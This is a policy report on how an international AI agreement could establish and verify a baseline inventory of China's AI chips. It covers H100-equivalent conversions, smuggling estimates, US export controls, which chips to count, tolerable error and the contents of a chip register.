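# Establishing and checking a baseline inventory of China's AI chips

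## What a baseline inventory is and why an agreement needs one

A baseline inventory of AI chips is a verified account of all the chips of an agreed kind that a country holds on a set date. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built or used mainly to train and run AI models. Any agreement that limits or monitors AI through its computing power has to start from such an inventory, because later changes (new production, imports, scrapped machines) mean little unless the parties know the starting stock. No public inventory of this kind exists for China. Chinese companies have bought chips from American firms, legally and illegally, and now get a large share of their chips from domestic makers.

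Outside estimates give an idea of how much is unknown. Researchers state them in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that counts each chip as a fraction or multiple of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can access about 2.8 million H100e, of which roughly a million is rented from data centres abroad and some 1.8 million is inside the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025 and that this was about a third of the Chinese total, which implies a total near 2 million.

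The central figures agree fairly well, but the ranges around them are wide. Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, a width of 1.3 million, or about twice what the American AI company xAI had at the time. If an agreement allowed China 200,000 additional H100e a year, the uncertainty about smuggled chips alone would equal more than six years of that allowance.

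### AI chips and the H100-equivalent

"Chip" can refer to several different objects, and a count depends on which one is meant. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each copy, once cut out, is called a die, and the logic die is the part that does the arithmetic. It processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so most leading AI chips also carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic die. A packaging plant mounts both on a common base, and buyers call the finished package an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs through the supply chain: logic, memory and packaging.

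Assemblers then mount the packages in servers, often eight to a server, and operators wire the servers into clusters. *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a Chinese project that called for 625 servers, and therefore about 5,000 H100s.

An inspector who counts servers will miss dies in storage, which are not yet AI chips but can be made into them. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, builds its Ascend 910C from two dies of the type used in its earlier 910B. In *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, Tom's Hardware reported estimates that Huawei used shell companies to obtain around 3 million of these dies in 2024 from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, enough for 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs.

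To add unlike chips together, Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Owners*, uses this conversion for each model of chip and sums the results:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Eight-bit operations are calculations on coarsely rounded numbers, and AI models work well with this rounding. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit performance instead.

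The unit measures only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read that memory, how well it exchanges data with neighbouring chips and how good its software is. It also relies on the maker's own specification, and ChinaTalk doubts that every Chinese chip performs as its maker promises.

The choice of measure can greatly change the count for Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for the Chinese market to fit under American limits. ChinaTalk converts an estimated 1.5 million H20s into about 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 apiece, based on arithmetic speed. Yet the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (4.0 terabytes a second against 3.35). Memory speed often limits how fast a language model writes text, because the model has to read its stored parameters from memory again and again. Measured by memory speed, the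 same H20s would equal nearly 1.8 million H100s, eight times ChinaTalk's figure. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably the better of the two chips for running models.

An agreement concerned with training could probably use H100e, but the unit would be badly misleading in an agreement concerned with how many AI systems a country can run at once. This is a reason to record in the inventory how many chips of each model there are, because that list can be converted into any unit the parties later prefer, while a total in H100e cannot be converted back into chips.

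### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares 1,000 AI chips at one data centre. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers and find all 1,000 as described. The state also has 200 chips in a different province that it has not declared. The declaration is correct but incomplete, because it covers only 83% of the state's 1,200 chips.

Nothing the inspectors do at the first site will reveal this. Monthly visits, seals on the racks and cameras will make them more certain of the 1,000 but won't help them find the 200. They can check correctness at the sites the state has declared, but to check completeness they need evidence that does not come from that state, such as sellers' records, customs data, factory output, electricity use or informants, and some way of visiting places that are not on the list.

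A state could also declare more chips than it owns. If it declares 1,000 but owns 900, it could later add 100 smuggled or newly made chips without changing the declared total. Inspectors can catch this by counting the chips, provided they count at the start.

### How export controls made the stock hard to count

Both stockpiling and smuggling resulted from export controls that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has revised repeatedly. Earlier restrictions targeted chipmaking equipment or named companies such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau extended them to advanced chips as a class, using thresholds for arithmetic performance and for the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links but roughly the same arithmetic performance.

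That lasted a year, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the thresholds in October 2023 and ruled out the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20. Chinese buyers had now seen legal chips banned at short notice, and they planned for it to happen again. Klotz, in *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, relays a report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent anticipated a ban on the H20 in 2024 and accumulated around a million of them, about a year's supply.

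The ban came in April 2025 as a new licence requirement. The administration reversed it three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while the American ban lasted. They had willing customers and faced little legal risk within China, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there.

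American policy then loosened. In December 2025 the Trump administration cleared sales of the H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory, as Khaleej Times reported in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January. Its conditions, published in the Federal Register, include capping shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers.

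Later events show why licences are a poor substitute for a count. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional documents described in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*, but it was unclear how many had been shipped. In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported, citing unnamed sources, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. Smaller numbers had reached the mainland, some through intermediaries. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. The numbers of chips approved, shipped and running in Chinese data centres can therefore differ, and an inventory needs a rule for whether to count chips waiting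 in Hong Kong.

In early 2026, export controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres, with some restrictions on users and uses. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau issued a rule restricting this. As The Vanguard USA explained in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely to be diverted.

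The incentive to smuggle remains despite all of these changes. CNA's sources put the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China at more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, roughly three times its price a year earlier. Sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers containing Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under export controls.

### Proposals that depend on finding existing chips

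The most demanding use of an inventory is in a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt on work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the figure the paper gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². To enforce these limits, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how both are used. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility.

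These numbers can be used to estimate how much training a gap in the inventory would allow. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves half of that, 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but the 200 missing chips in the earlier example could do it in about two months. Real hidden chips might be slower or harder to connect. Still, an uncertainty of a million H100e is enormous compared with a limit this low. The unit matters too, since 16 H100e corresponds to about 107 H20s.

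An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is less tied to a single policy. It examines how governments could verify a limit on the size of training runs without assuming a general halt. Governments would first locate the chips, then exclude facilities that could not support a large run, and then check how the remaining facilities are used. Excluding facilities is risky because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Several facilities with perhaps 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a run that none could manage alone, so Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

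They also treat locating chips as a goal in its own right, and an agreement could require nothing more. Inspectors would visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are, but owners could use the chips however they liked. Each government would learn roughly how much computing power the other has. A mistake in the inventory would then leave a government misinformed, but it would not by itself give the other side the means to break a limit.

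In all these versions, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on finding secret data centres. Distributed training makes any individual building less important, a covert site may be hard to detect, and chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments can watch.

ChinaTalk recommends that the US government require cloud companies to identify their customers, which would need no agreement with China. This could reveal more about the million or so H100e that Chinese firms rent abroad, but it would reveal very little about chips in China.

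### Why tracking new chips cannot replace the baseline

Since the supply chain is so narrow, it is tempting to skip the old stock and simply follow every chip made from now on. American legislators have moved in this direction: ETV Bharat, in *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), mentions Senate proposals that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that they do not end up in unauthorised places. Following new chips is probably the easier half of the job. The trouble is in the arithmetic of a material balance:

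stock now = opening stock + acquisitions − losses and transfers out

Perfect tracking gives only the last two terms. If the opening stock is uncertain by 1.3 million H100e, the current stock is uncertain by the same amount, and it stays that way until someone counts the old chips or they go out of use.

New chips can also contain parts stockpiled earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that even this output relies on stockpiled foreign HBM and smuggled HBM. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A monitor who started counting every wafer at a Chinese chip factory today would miss the HBM already in storage and any TSMC dies that Huawei has not yet used.

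Scher and Thiergart describe ways a chip could prove its location remotely, for instance through the time it takes to answer signals from servers in known places. Manufacturers could build these into future chips. Chips already in use would need a second processor added alongside them, and whoever adds it must first know where the chips are.

The baseline becomes less important over time, at least under some agreements. Half a million undeclared H100e would be a quarter of a Chinese stock of 2 million but only 5% of a stock of 10 million, and old chips eventually fail. If the purpose is to keep a rough picture of each country's computing power, a poor opening count may become tolerable after some years of growth. Time helps much less under a halt, which would restrain the growth that makes the hidden stock a smaller share of the total. A halt's limits are also absolute quantities, so 200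 undeclared chips are as useful to a violator in the fifth year as in the first, as long as they keep running.

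## Deciding which chips count and how exact the count must be

Before anyone counts China's AI chips, the parties to an agreement have to decide which ones to include and how large an error they can accept. The choice of which chips to include can alone change the total by a million H100e, nearly as much as all the uncertainty about smuggling.

### A performance line or a list of products

The simplest definition is a list of models, such as the H100, the H20 and the Ascend 910C. An inspector can check the label on a chip against the list, so nobody has to argue about specifications. But a maker can slightly alter a chip and give it a new name, and the list won't cover that chip until the parties amend it.

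A performance line covers every chip above a stated speed, including chips not yet designed. American regulators use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,824. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives nearly the same TPP. Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it into H100 equivalents (H100e).

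Chipmakers respond to a threshold by designing chips that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its test for link speed with one for performance density, roughly the computing performance per unit of silicon area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the Bureau also created a "grey zone" of chips below the new threshold, which exporters had to notify it about in advance.

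The speed threshold for counting a chip matters a great deal for China because so many of its chips are slow. Suppose an agreement counted only chips with at least half the speed of an H100. Applied to ChinaTalk's April 2026 tally, this threshold would include the Ascend 910C, the H800 and the smuggled Nvidia chips, but exclude every H20, A100 and Ascend 910B, and every chip from the smaller Chinese makers. The excluded chips number about 3.6 million and total about 730,000 H100e, or 40% of the computing power inside China. Huawei could also stay below the threshold by putting one die in each package instead of two, since the two-die 910C rates at about three quarters of an H100 and the 910B at about a third.

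In their draft agreement for a halt, Scher and colleagues doubt that a clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They would instead require monitoring for any set of chips that could train or run AI models and whose combined capacity exceeds a threshold, however slow each chip is. This removes most of the incentive to design weaker chips, but inspectors have to correctly add up the capacity of different kinds of chips.

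Rules can also combine named models with performance thresholds. The American rule of January 2026 on sales to China gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, it limits both TPP (21,000) and memory speed (6,500 gigabytes a second). For an inventory, a performance threshold set low, plus a list of known models, would probably work best, because inspectors could use the list every day and the threshold would cover any chips missing from it.

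Whichever definition the parties choose, they should not state the permitted error as a number of chips, because chips differ widely in computing power. In ChinaTalk's tally, Chinese buyers legally obtained about 2 million foreign chips. About 1.5 million of these were H20s, which together supplied 224,000 H100e, less than half of the total computing power. An inventory that missed 100,000 chips would be short by 15,000 H100e if they were H20s and by about 250,000 H100e if they were Nvidia B200s.

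### Gaming cards

Nvidia's gaming cards can do the arithmetic that AI models need. Leaving them out keeps the count manageable and spares millions of private owners from being included. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's trade association, raised this concern about an American licensing rule, which it said covered mainstream data-centre and consumer products regardless of their use or how small the cluster was. But if gaming cards are left out, a company could buy them in bulk and fit them into servers without the cards being counted. There seems to be no public estimate of how many Chinese companies do this, and ChinaTalk's tally contains no gaming cards.

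The draft by Scher and colleagues allows the definition of an AI chip to include hardware that owners can effectively repurpose, but a single card in a home computer would fall below its threshold for groups of chips. A group exceeds the threshold when it has more than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. If a gaming card had a quarter of the H100's speed and 24 gigabytes of memory, the 54th card would put its owner over the memory limit, although the speed limit alone would allow 64.

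The speed limit would allow an owner more than a hundred H20s, but the memory limit allows only 13, enough for one eight-chip server but not two. The memory limit therefore partly corrects the bias of H100e against chips that are slow but have large memories.

### Installed, boxed and broken chips

Counting only installed chips is appealing because they stand in racks, draw power and can be inspected. But it also lets an owner cheat easily by removing chips before the inspectors come.

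The number of idle chips could be very large. ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on demand, was that Chinese AI systems needed at least about 558,000 H100e for the work they do. Its total of 2.8 million depends on the assumption that only 20% of the fleet was in use at a given moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet fully online. The 20% comes from conversations and common opinion and could easily be wrong, but if it is roughly right, an inventory that counted only chips in use would find about a fifth of the stock.

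Counting broken chips overstates a country's computing power, and ChinaTalk's total makes no deduction for chips that have burned out. But excluding them would let an owner hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Repair shops can also fix some broken chips and take usable parts from others. Scher and colleagues therefore treat every broken or surplus chip as functional until inspectors have certified its destruction, and they prohibit salvage without permission. They suggest that governments could buy broken chips at a reduced price to give owners a reason to hand them over. Counting broken chips until their destruction is certified seems right for a baseline, which can list them separately so that they do not inflate the estimate of the country's usable computing power.

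### Unpackaged dies and memory

An agreement that counts only finished chips would leave out logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Neither can train anything on its own, but they can later be packaged into chips that won't appear in any record of past chip sales. Huawei reportedly obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC. With enough memory, these would make about 1.1 million H100e as finished 910Cs, though it is uncertain how many of the dies Huawei has already used.

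In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register covers chips in clusters, and factory monitoring covers new production from the making of memory and logic dies onwards. Parts made before monitoring began would be recorded only when a monitored plant packaged them, so the register and the monitoring could both miss a hidden packaging plant with a hidden store of parts.

American export law offers a precedent for listing parts separately from finished chips. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security placed high-bandwidth memory under a separate control heading, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. An inventory could likewise have a second schedule that counts wafers, logic dies and memory stacks by the piece. Converting these counts into H100e at the outset would be a mistake, because the scarcest part determines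 how many chips a factory can finish, and which part is scarcest changes over time.

### Chips in China, chips owned abroad and rented chips

ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1.03 million that Chinese users access remotely in other countries. An inventory limited to Chinese territory would count only about 1.8 million, missing more than a third of the computing power even if no one hid any chips. The remote portion is also the least certain part of the estimate, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e.

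That remote figure includes both dedicated clusters set up abroad for Chinese companies and ordinary rental from cloud companies. ByteDance, for example, uses a dedicated cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor with the American company Oracle.

If chips are counted by territory, two countries won't count the same chip, because each chip is in one place at a time, and the host government can let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues use this rule, making each state responsible for the clusters in its jurisdiction. It works in their scheme because they want nearly every country to join. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a cluster in Johor would be in neither side's inventory, and a Chinese company could move its training there.

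Counting chips that Chinese companies own abroad would close part of this gap. American licensing already follows ownership to some extent. Since November 2023, the Bureau has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). But in May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing a related rule, creating an opening that took a year to close, according to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. One industry source guessed that hundreds of thousands of chips had been shipped in the meantime. The guidance that closed the opening did not make data centres stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. An ownership rule would bring these chips into the count, but a company could avoid this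 by selling them to a friendly firm in a third country and renting them back.

Counting rented chips deals with that manoeuvre and comes closest to measuring what Chinese developers can do, but it is also the hardest rule to apply. A customer can rent 5,000 chips in March and none in April, when an American company may be using the same chips. Inspectors can read a serial number off a chip, but they need the cloud company's records to learn who was using it. Beijing may not have those records either, so it might be unable to declare the figure itself.

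Estimates of how much difference rental makes vary with the date and the estimator. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model in November 2026 and put remote access at about a fifth of China's computing power, down from more than a third in April. Of the computing power that can train the most advanced models, it estimated that rented clusters made up a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. In April, ChinaTalk had thought that delays over long distances would probably prevent large-scale training on foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated a similar share. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press article, reports the institute's figures as 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

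Those forecasts may not survive the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, which sets its limit at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Negotiators could borrow several of the rule's definitions:

- Capacity counts across linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes data centres that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot escape by splitting one cluster between buildings.
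- The user's ultimate parent decides its nationality, and going through an intermediary does not help. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also reaches customers who train or supply models for restricted companies.
- Chips already abroad can come under control later. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs permission at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence.

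The rule has gaps. It exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see. It does not currently cover data centres in the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to clarify this. It also seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres. Its legal basis is open to challenge too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that export rules did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously.

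Even so, the rule should produce records that a baseline could use. Suppliers must keep evidence of how foreign data centres check their customers. When American-headquartered companies receive chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil without a licence, the exporter must report the product, quantity and destination every month. But Washington would hold these records, and China might not accept them as evidence.

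The parties could record each chip's location and owner, and list rented capacity abroad in a separate schedule. They could then calculate a total by territory, by ownership or with rentals included, without first settling the whole argument over which chips count. They would count some chips twice if they added the schedules together without checking for overlap.

### The cut-off date

A baseline needs a single cutoff date to determine which chips it includes. Scher and colleagues give each party 120 days after the agreement enters into force to submit a register of its clusters, with an update at least every 90 days. Owners need time to gather serial numbers, but they can also use that time to hide chips, and new chips keep arriving. If China's computing power grew at an even pace along the path the Institute for Progress forecast, it would gain roughly a million H100e in 120 days, including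 rented chips.

Setting the inventory at a past date would make chips harder to hide, because invoices and shipping records would already exist. But the parties would have to reconstruct where every chip had been, and smuggled chips have the poorest records. A future date allows a physical count but gives advance warning to anyone who wants to hide chips. Perhaps the best compromise is to count the chips held on the date of signature and forbid unreported movements until inspectors finish. The draft's rule requiring 14 days' notice before any transfer would serve this purpose if it applied from the first day.

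Chips in transit need a rule too. About 600,000 H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong and, at about one H100e each, they equal a third of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. If the exporting country removes chips from its inventory on export and the importing country adds them on delivery, chips in transit on the cut-off date appear in neither inventory. Making the exporting country responsible for them until the importer confirms receipt would prevent this.

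### The threshold of 16 H100e

Few agreements will try to find every chip, however wide their scope. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, as a compromise between several aims. A cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² operations, where their monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Very few private individuals own that many chips. A lower threshold would cover more chips but would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. They expect even a threshold of 16 to be challenging to enforce, and consider that it might one day have to fall to 8.

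The American rule on remote access allows far more. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. An earlier American rule, never enforced and now rescinded, would have let a buyer in many countries receive 26.9 million TPP a year under a low-volume exception, according to Export Compliance Daily. That is about 1,700 H100s. Regulators can allow exemptions this large if they want to slow a rival's largest projects, but the same exemptions would defeat a halt.

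The obvious way to evade any threshold is to hold chips in lots too small to meet it. Hiding 10,000 H100e this way would take 625 lots of 16, each filling two ordinary eight-chip servers. The draft forbids owners from splitting up existing clusters to get under the threshold, rotating chips between sites or using small lots for prohibited training. It also counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on a task together or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centres.

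These provisions make small lots less useful for training while they remain apart, but do little to stop someone from collecting the servers in one building later. Scher and colleagues ask governments to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above 1 H100e, and they don't expect many loose chips to remain once the clusters are registered. That may be true in the United States, but it is less certain in China, where smugglers have spent years moving servers through small companies. A baseline could reduce the risk by requiring an estimate of all chips held below the threshold, even if nobody registers their locations.

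### How many hidden chips an agreement can tolerate

The acceptable error depends on what hidden chips could do before anyone noticed them. For an agreement that limits training runs, a simple formula gives the time that a violator would need:

time in seconds = training limit in operations ÷ (hidden H100e × 10¹⁵)

The 10¹⁵ is the number of useful operations one H100 performs per second at 8-bit precision when running at half its peak speed. Scher and colleagues use the same assumptions and call them realistic but optimistic. The formula also assumes the hidden chips are networked well enough to work as one machine.

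The draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that the American government once used to single out the most advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the same unenforced rule would have controlled exports of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. If an inventory counted 95% of the 1.8 million H100e inside China, the hidden stock would be 90,000 H100e.

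| Hidden H100e | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 90,000 | 3 hours | 13 days |

If the inventory were 95% complete, the uncounted chips could exceed the lower limit within a few hours and the higher limit of 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. Even if it were 99% complete, the missing 18,000 H100e could reach the higher limit in about two months.

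Less favourable assumptions lengthen these times. Training at 16-bit precision would double them, and achieving a quarter of peak speed instead of half would double them again. With both changes, 90,000 H100e would need 12 hours to reach the lower limit and 51 days to reach the higher one. The extra time might help inspectors under the higher limit but would hardly matter under the lower one. The type of chip could make more difference. If the hidden stock were all H20s, 90,000 H100e would mean about 600,000 chips, and connecting them all in secret would be a huge construction project.

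Nuclear inspectors decide how much error matters in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agency also sets a detection time, within which inspectors aim to discover that a significant quantity has gone missing. It is one month for plutonium that is ready for use in a weapon and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

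Turning the formula round gives an equivalent for chips:

significant quantity in H100e = training limit ÷ (10¹⁵ × detection time in seconds)

If inspectors could reliably find a secret training cluster within 90 days, the significant quantity would be about 130 H100e under a limit of 10²⁴ operations and about 13,000 under a limit of 10²⁶. Halving the detection time would double both quantities.

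The comparison with plutonium is useful but imperfect. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but any number of chips can finish a training run if nobody interrupts it, so a significant quantity of chips can only be defined for a given detection time. Chips can also be reused for another run the next day, unlike the plutonium in a bomb.

Thirteen thousand H100e is 0.7% of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, and about 1% of the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled chips. Estimates from trade and production data cannot come close to this precision. A training limit of 10²⁶ operations might still be enforceable if inspectors also searched well for hidden clusters. Under a limit of 10²⁴, no inventory of China's chips seems likely to be exact enough, and the parties would have to rely heavily on other evidence, such as informants and intelligence about the researchers.

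Where an agreement only informs each government about the other's computing power, an error of 5% would probably not change anyone's policy.

### Whether the tolerance grows as chips age

An inaccurate baseline could become more accurate as hidden chips wear out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. But chips kept in boxes for later use probably last longer, and it is unclear how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them.

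Progress in software has the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 27 over three years. If half of a hidden stock failed in that time, the surviving chips could still train a model of the same ability more than 13 times as fast as the whole stock could at the start. To hold the danger constant, negotiators would have to lower the training limit repeatedly, and they could tolerate fewer hidden chips each time.

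This is one reason the draft also restricts research on AI algorithms. If those restrictions worked, the tolerance would grow slowly as old chips failed. If they did not, the baseline would have to become more exact each year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would then eventually become dangerous too.

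## Obtaining a declaration from China and its companies

Once the parties have agreed which chips to count and the date the count applies to, China has to declare what it holds. Outsiders can check a declaration but would struggle to write one themselves, because usually only a chip's owner knows where it is. The Chinese government probably does not have a complete list either, and if it did, it would have reasons to leave chips off it.

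### What a usable register contains

Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a detailed specimen. Each party would send a register of its clusters to a technical body that the United States and China oversee together. An entry gives the location of the cluster, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available", and their interconnects, meaning the links that let the chips work together. An entry for an invented site might look like this, with three fields at the end that Article V does not list:

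| Field | Sample entry | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Hall 2 of a named data centre in Guizhou, with coordinates | Where to go |
| Type | Nvidia H20, 96 gigabytes | Conversion into H100e or another unit |
| Quantity | 1,000 chips, 960 of them in 120 servers | Number to expect |
| Identifiers | 1,000 serial numbers, by server | Detecting chips that appear at two sites |
| Interconnects | Fast links within each server, 400 gigabits a second between servers | Whether the chips could train one model together |
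| Owner and user | A cloud company, with two rental customers | Whom to ask |
| Acquisition | Purchase from a distributor, March 2025 | Comparison with the seller's records |
| Condition | 960 installed, 30 boxed, 10 broken | Explaining chips that draw no power |

At 0.15 H100e apiece, this site has about 150 H100e, well over the draft's threshold of 16.

The words "where available" leave a gap, because someone with smuggled chips could remove the serial numbers and declare the chips without them. Nobody could then trace the chips to a seller. Inspectors could close most of this gap by tagging every chip that lacks a serial number.

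Owners will be most reluctant to fill in the acquisition field, but it would probably be the most useful one for finding missing chips, because its entries can be checked against sellers' records. If distributors sold 1.5 million H20s in China and the register lists 1.2 million, Beijing has to explain the other 300,000.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes collecting this information from sellers as well. Chipmakers and their suppliers would report production, specifications and sales to an international body, and inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large users. A Chinese declaration could include separate lists from Huawei and the other domestic chipmakers. Beijing could order them all to give false figures, but it would have to make the details match across many companies.

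A register goes out of date as soon as someone moves a server. In addition to updates every 90 days, the draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires the technical body to approve each transfer before it happens, and lets inspectors watch. The 14 days' notice gives the body time to decide. In an emergency, an owner may move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. Inspectors would also supervise the destruction of scrapped chips, so that an owner could not report 1,000 chips as scrapped and send them to a secret site.

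### Counting the chips at home first

A government has to find the chips on its own territory, and other governments have to confirm that it has not hidden any. Scher and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Beijing could honestly declare every chip it found and still leave out hundreds of thousands that their owners had hidden from it.

The large cloud companies are the easiest to count. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance need asset lists to run their data centres, though a parent company may know less about servers its subsidiaries keep in storage. State telecom companies such as China Mobile answer to the government, but they also house customers' servers. Unless the rules specify whether the owner or the host reports these servers, both may report them or neither may. Universities may buy a server or two at a time from separate research grants. Scher and colleagues expect domestic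 authorities to obtain academic purchase records easily, and those records would cover most of these machines.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, not to the civilian ministries that would presumably run a count, so only the top leadership could make them take part. Small resellers have no power to refuse, but their stock is hard to count because it changes from week to week, sits in boxes and may include smuggled servers. Scher and colleagues suggest that police and regulators look for this stock by checking distributors' financial records, interviewing data-centre technicians and running sting operations.

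ChinaTalk's tally implies that China has more than 4 million AI chips, so completing a register in 120 days would mean adding over 33,000 chips a day. Software can read the serial numbers of most installed chips, but someone has to unbox the uninstalled ones to read theirs.

It is also unclear which agency would be in charge. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article about reporting AI incidents, Lee and Hedlin point out that the Chinese government has broad authority over technology companies but divides AI oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. The same division would complicate a chip count.

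### What Chinese authorities already collect

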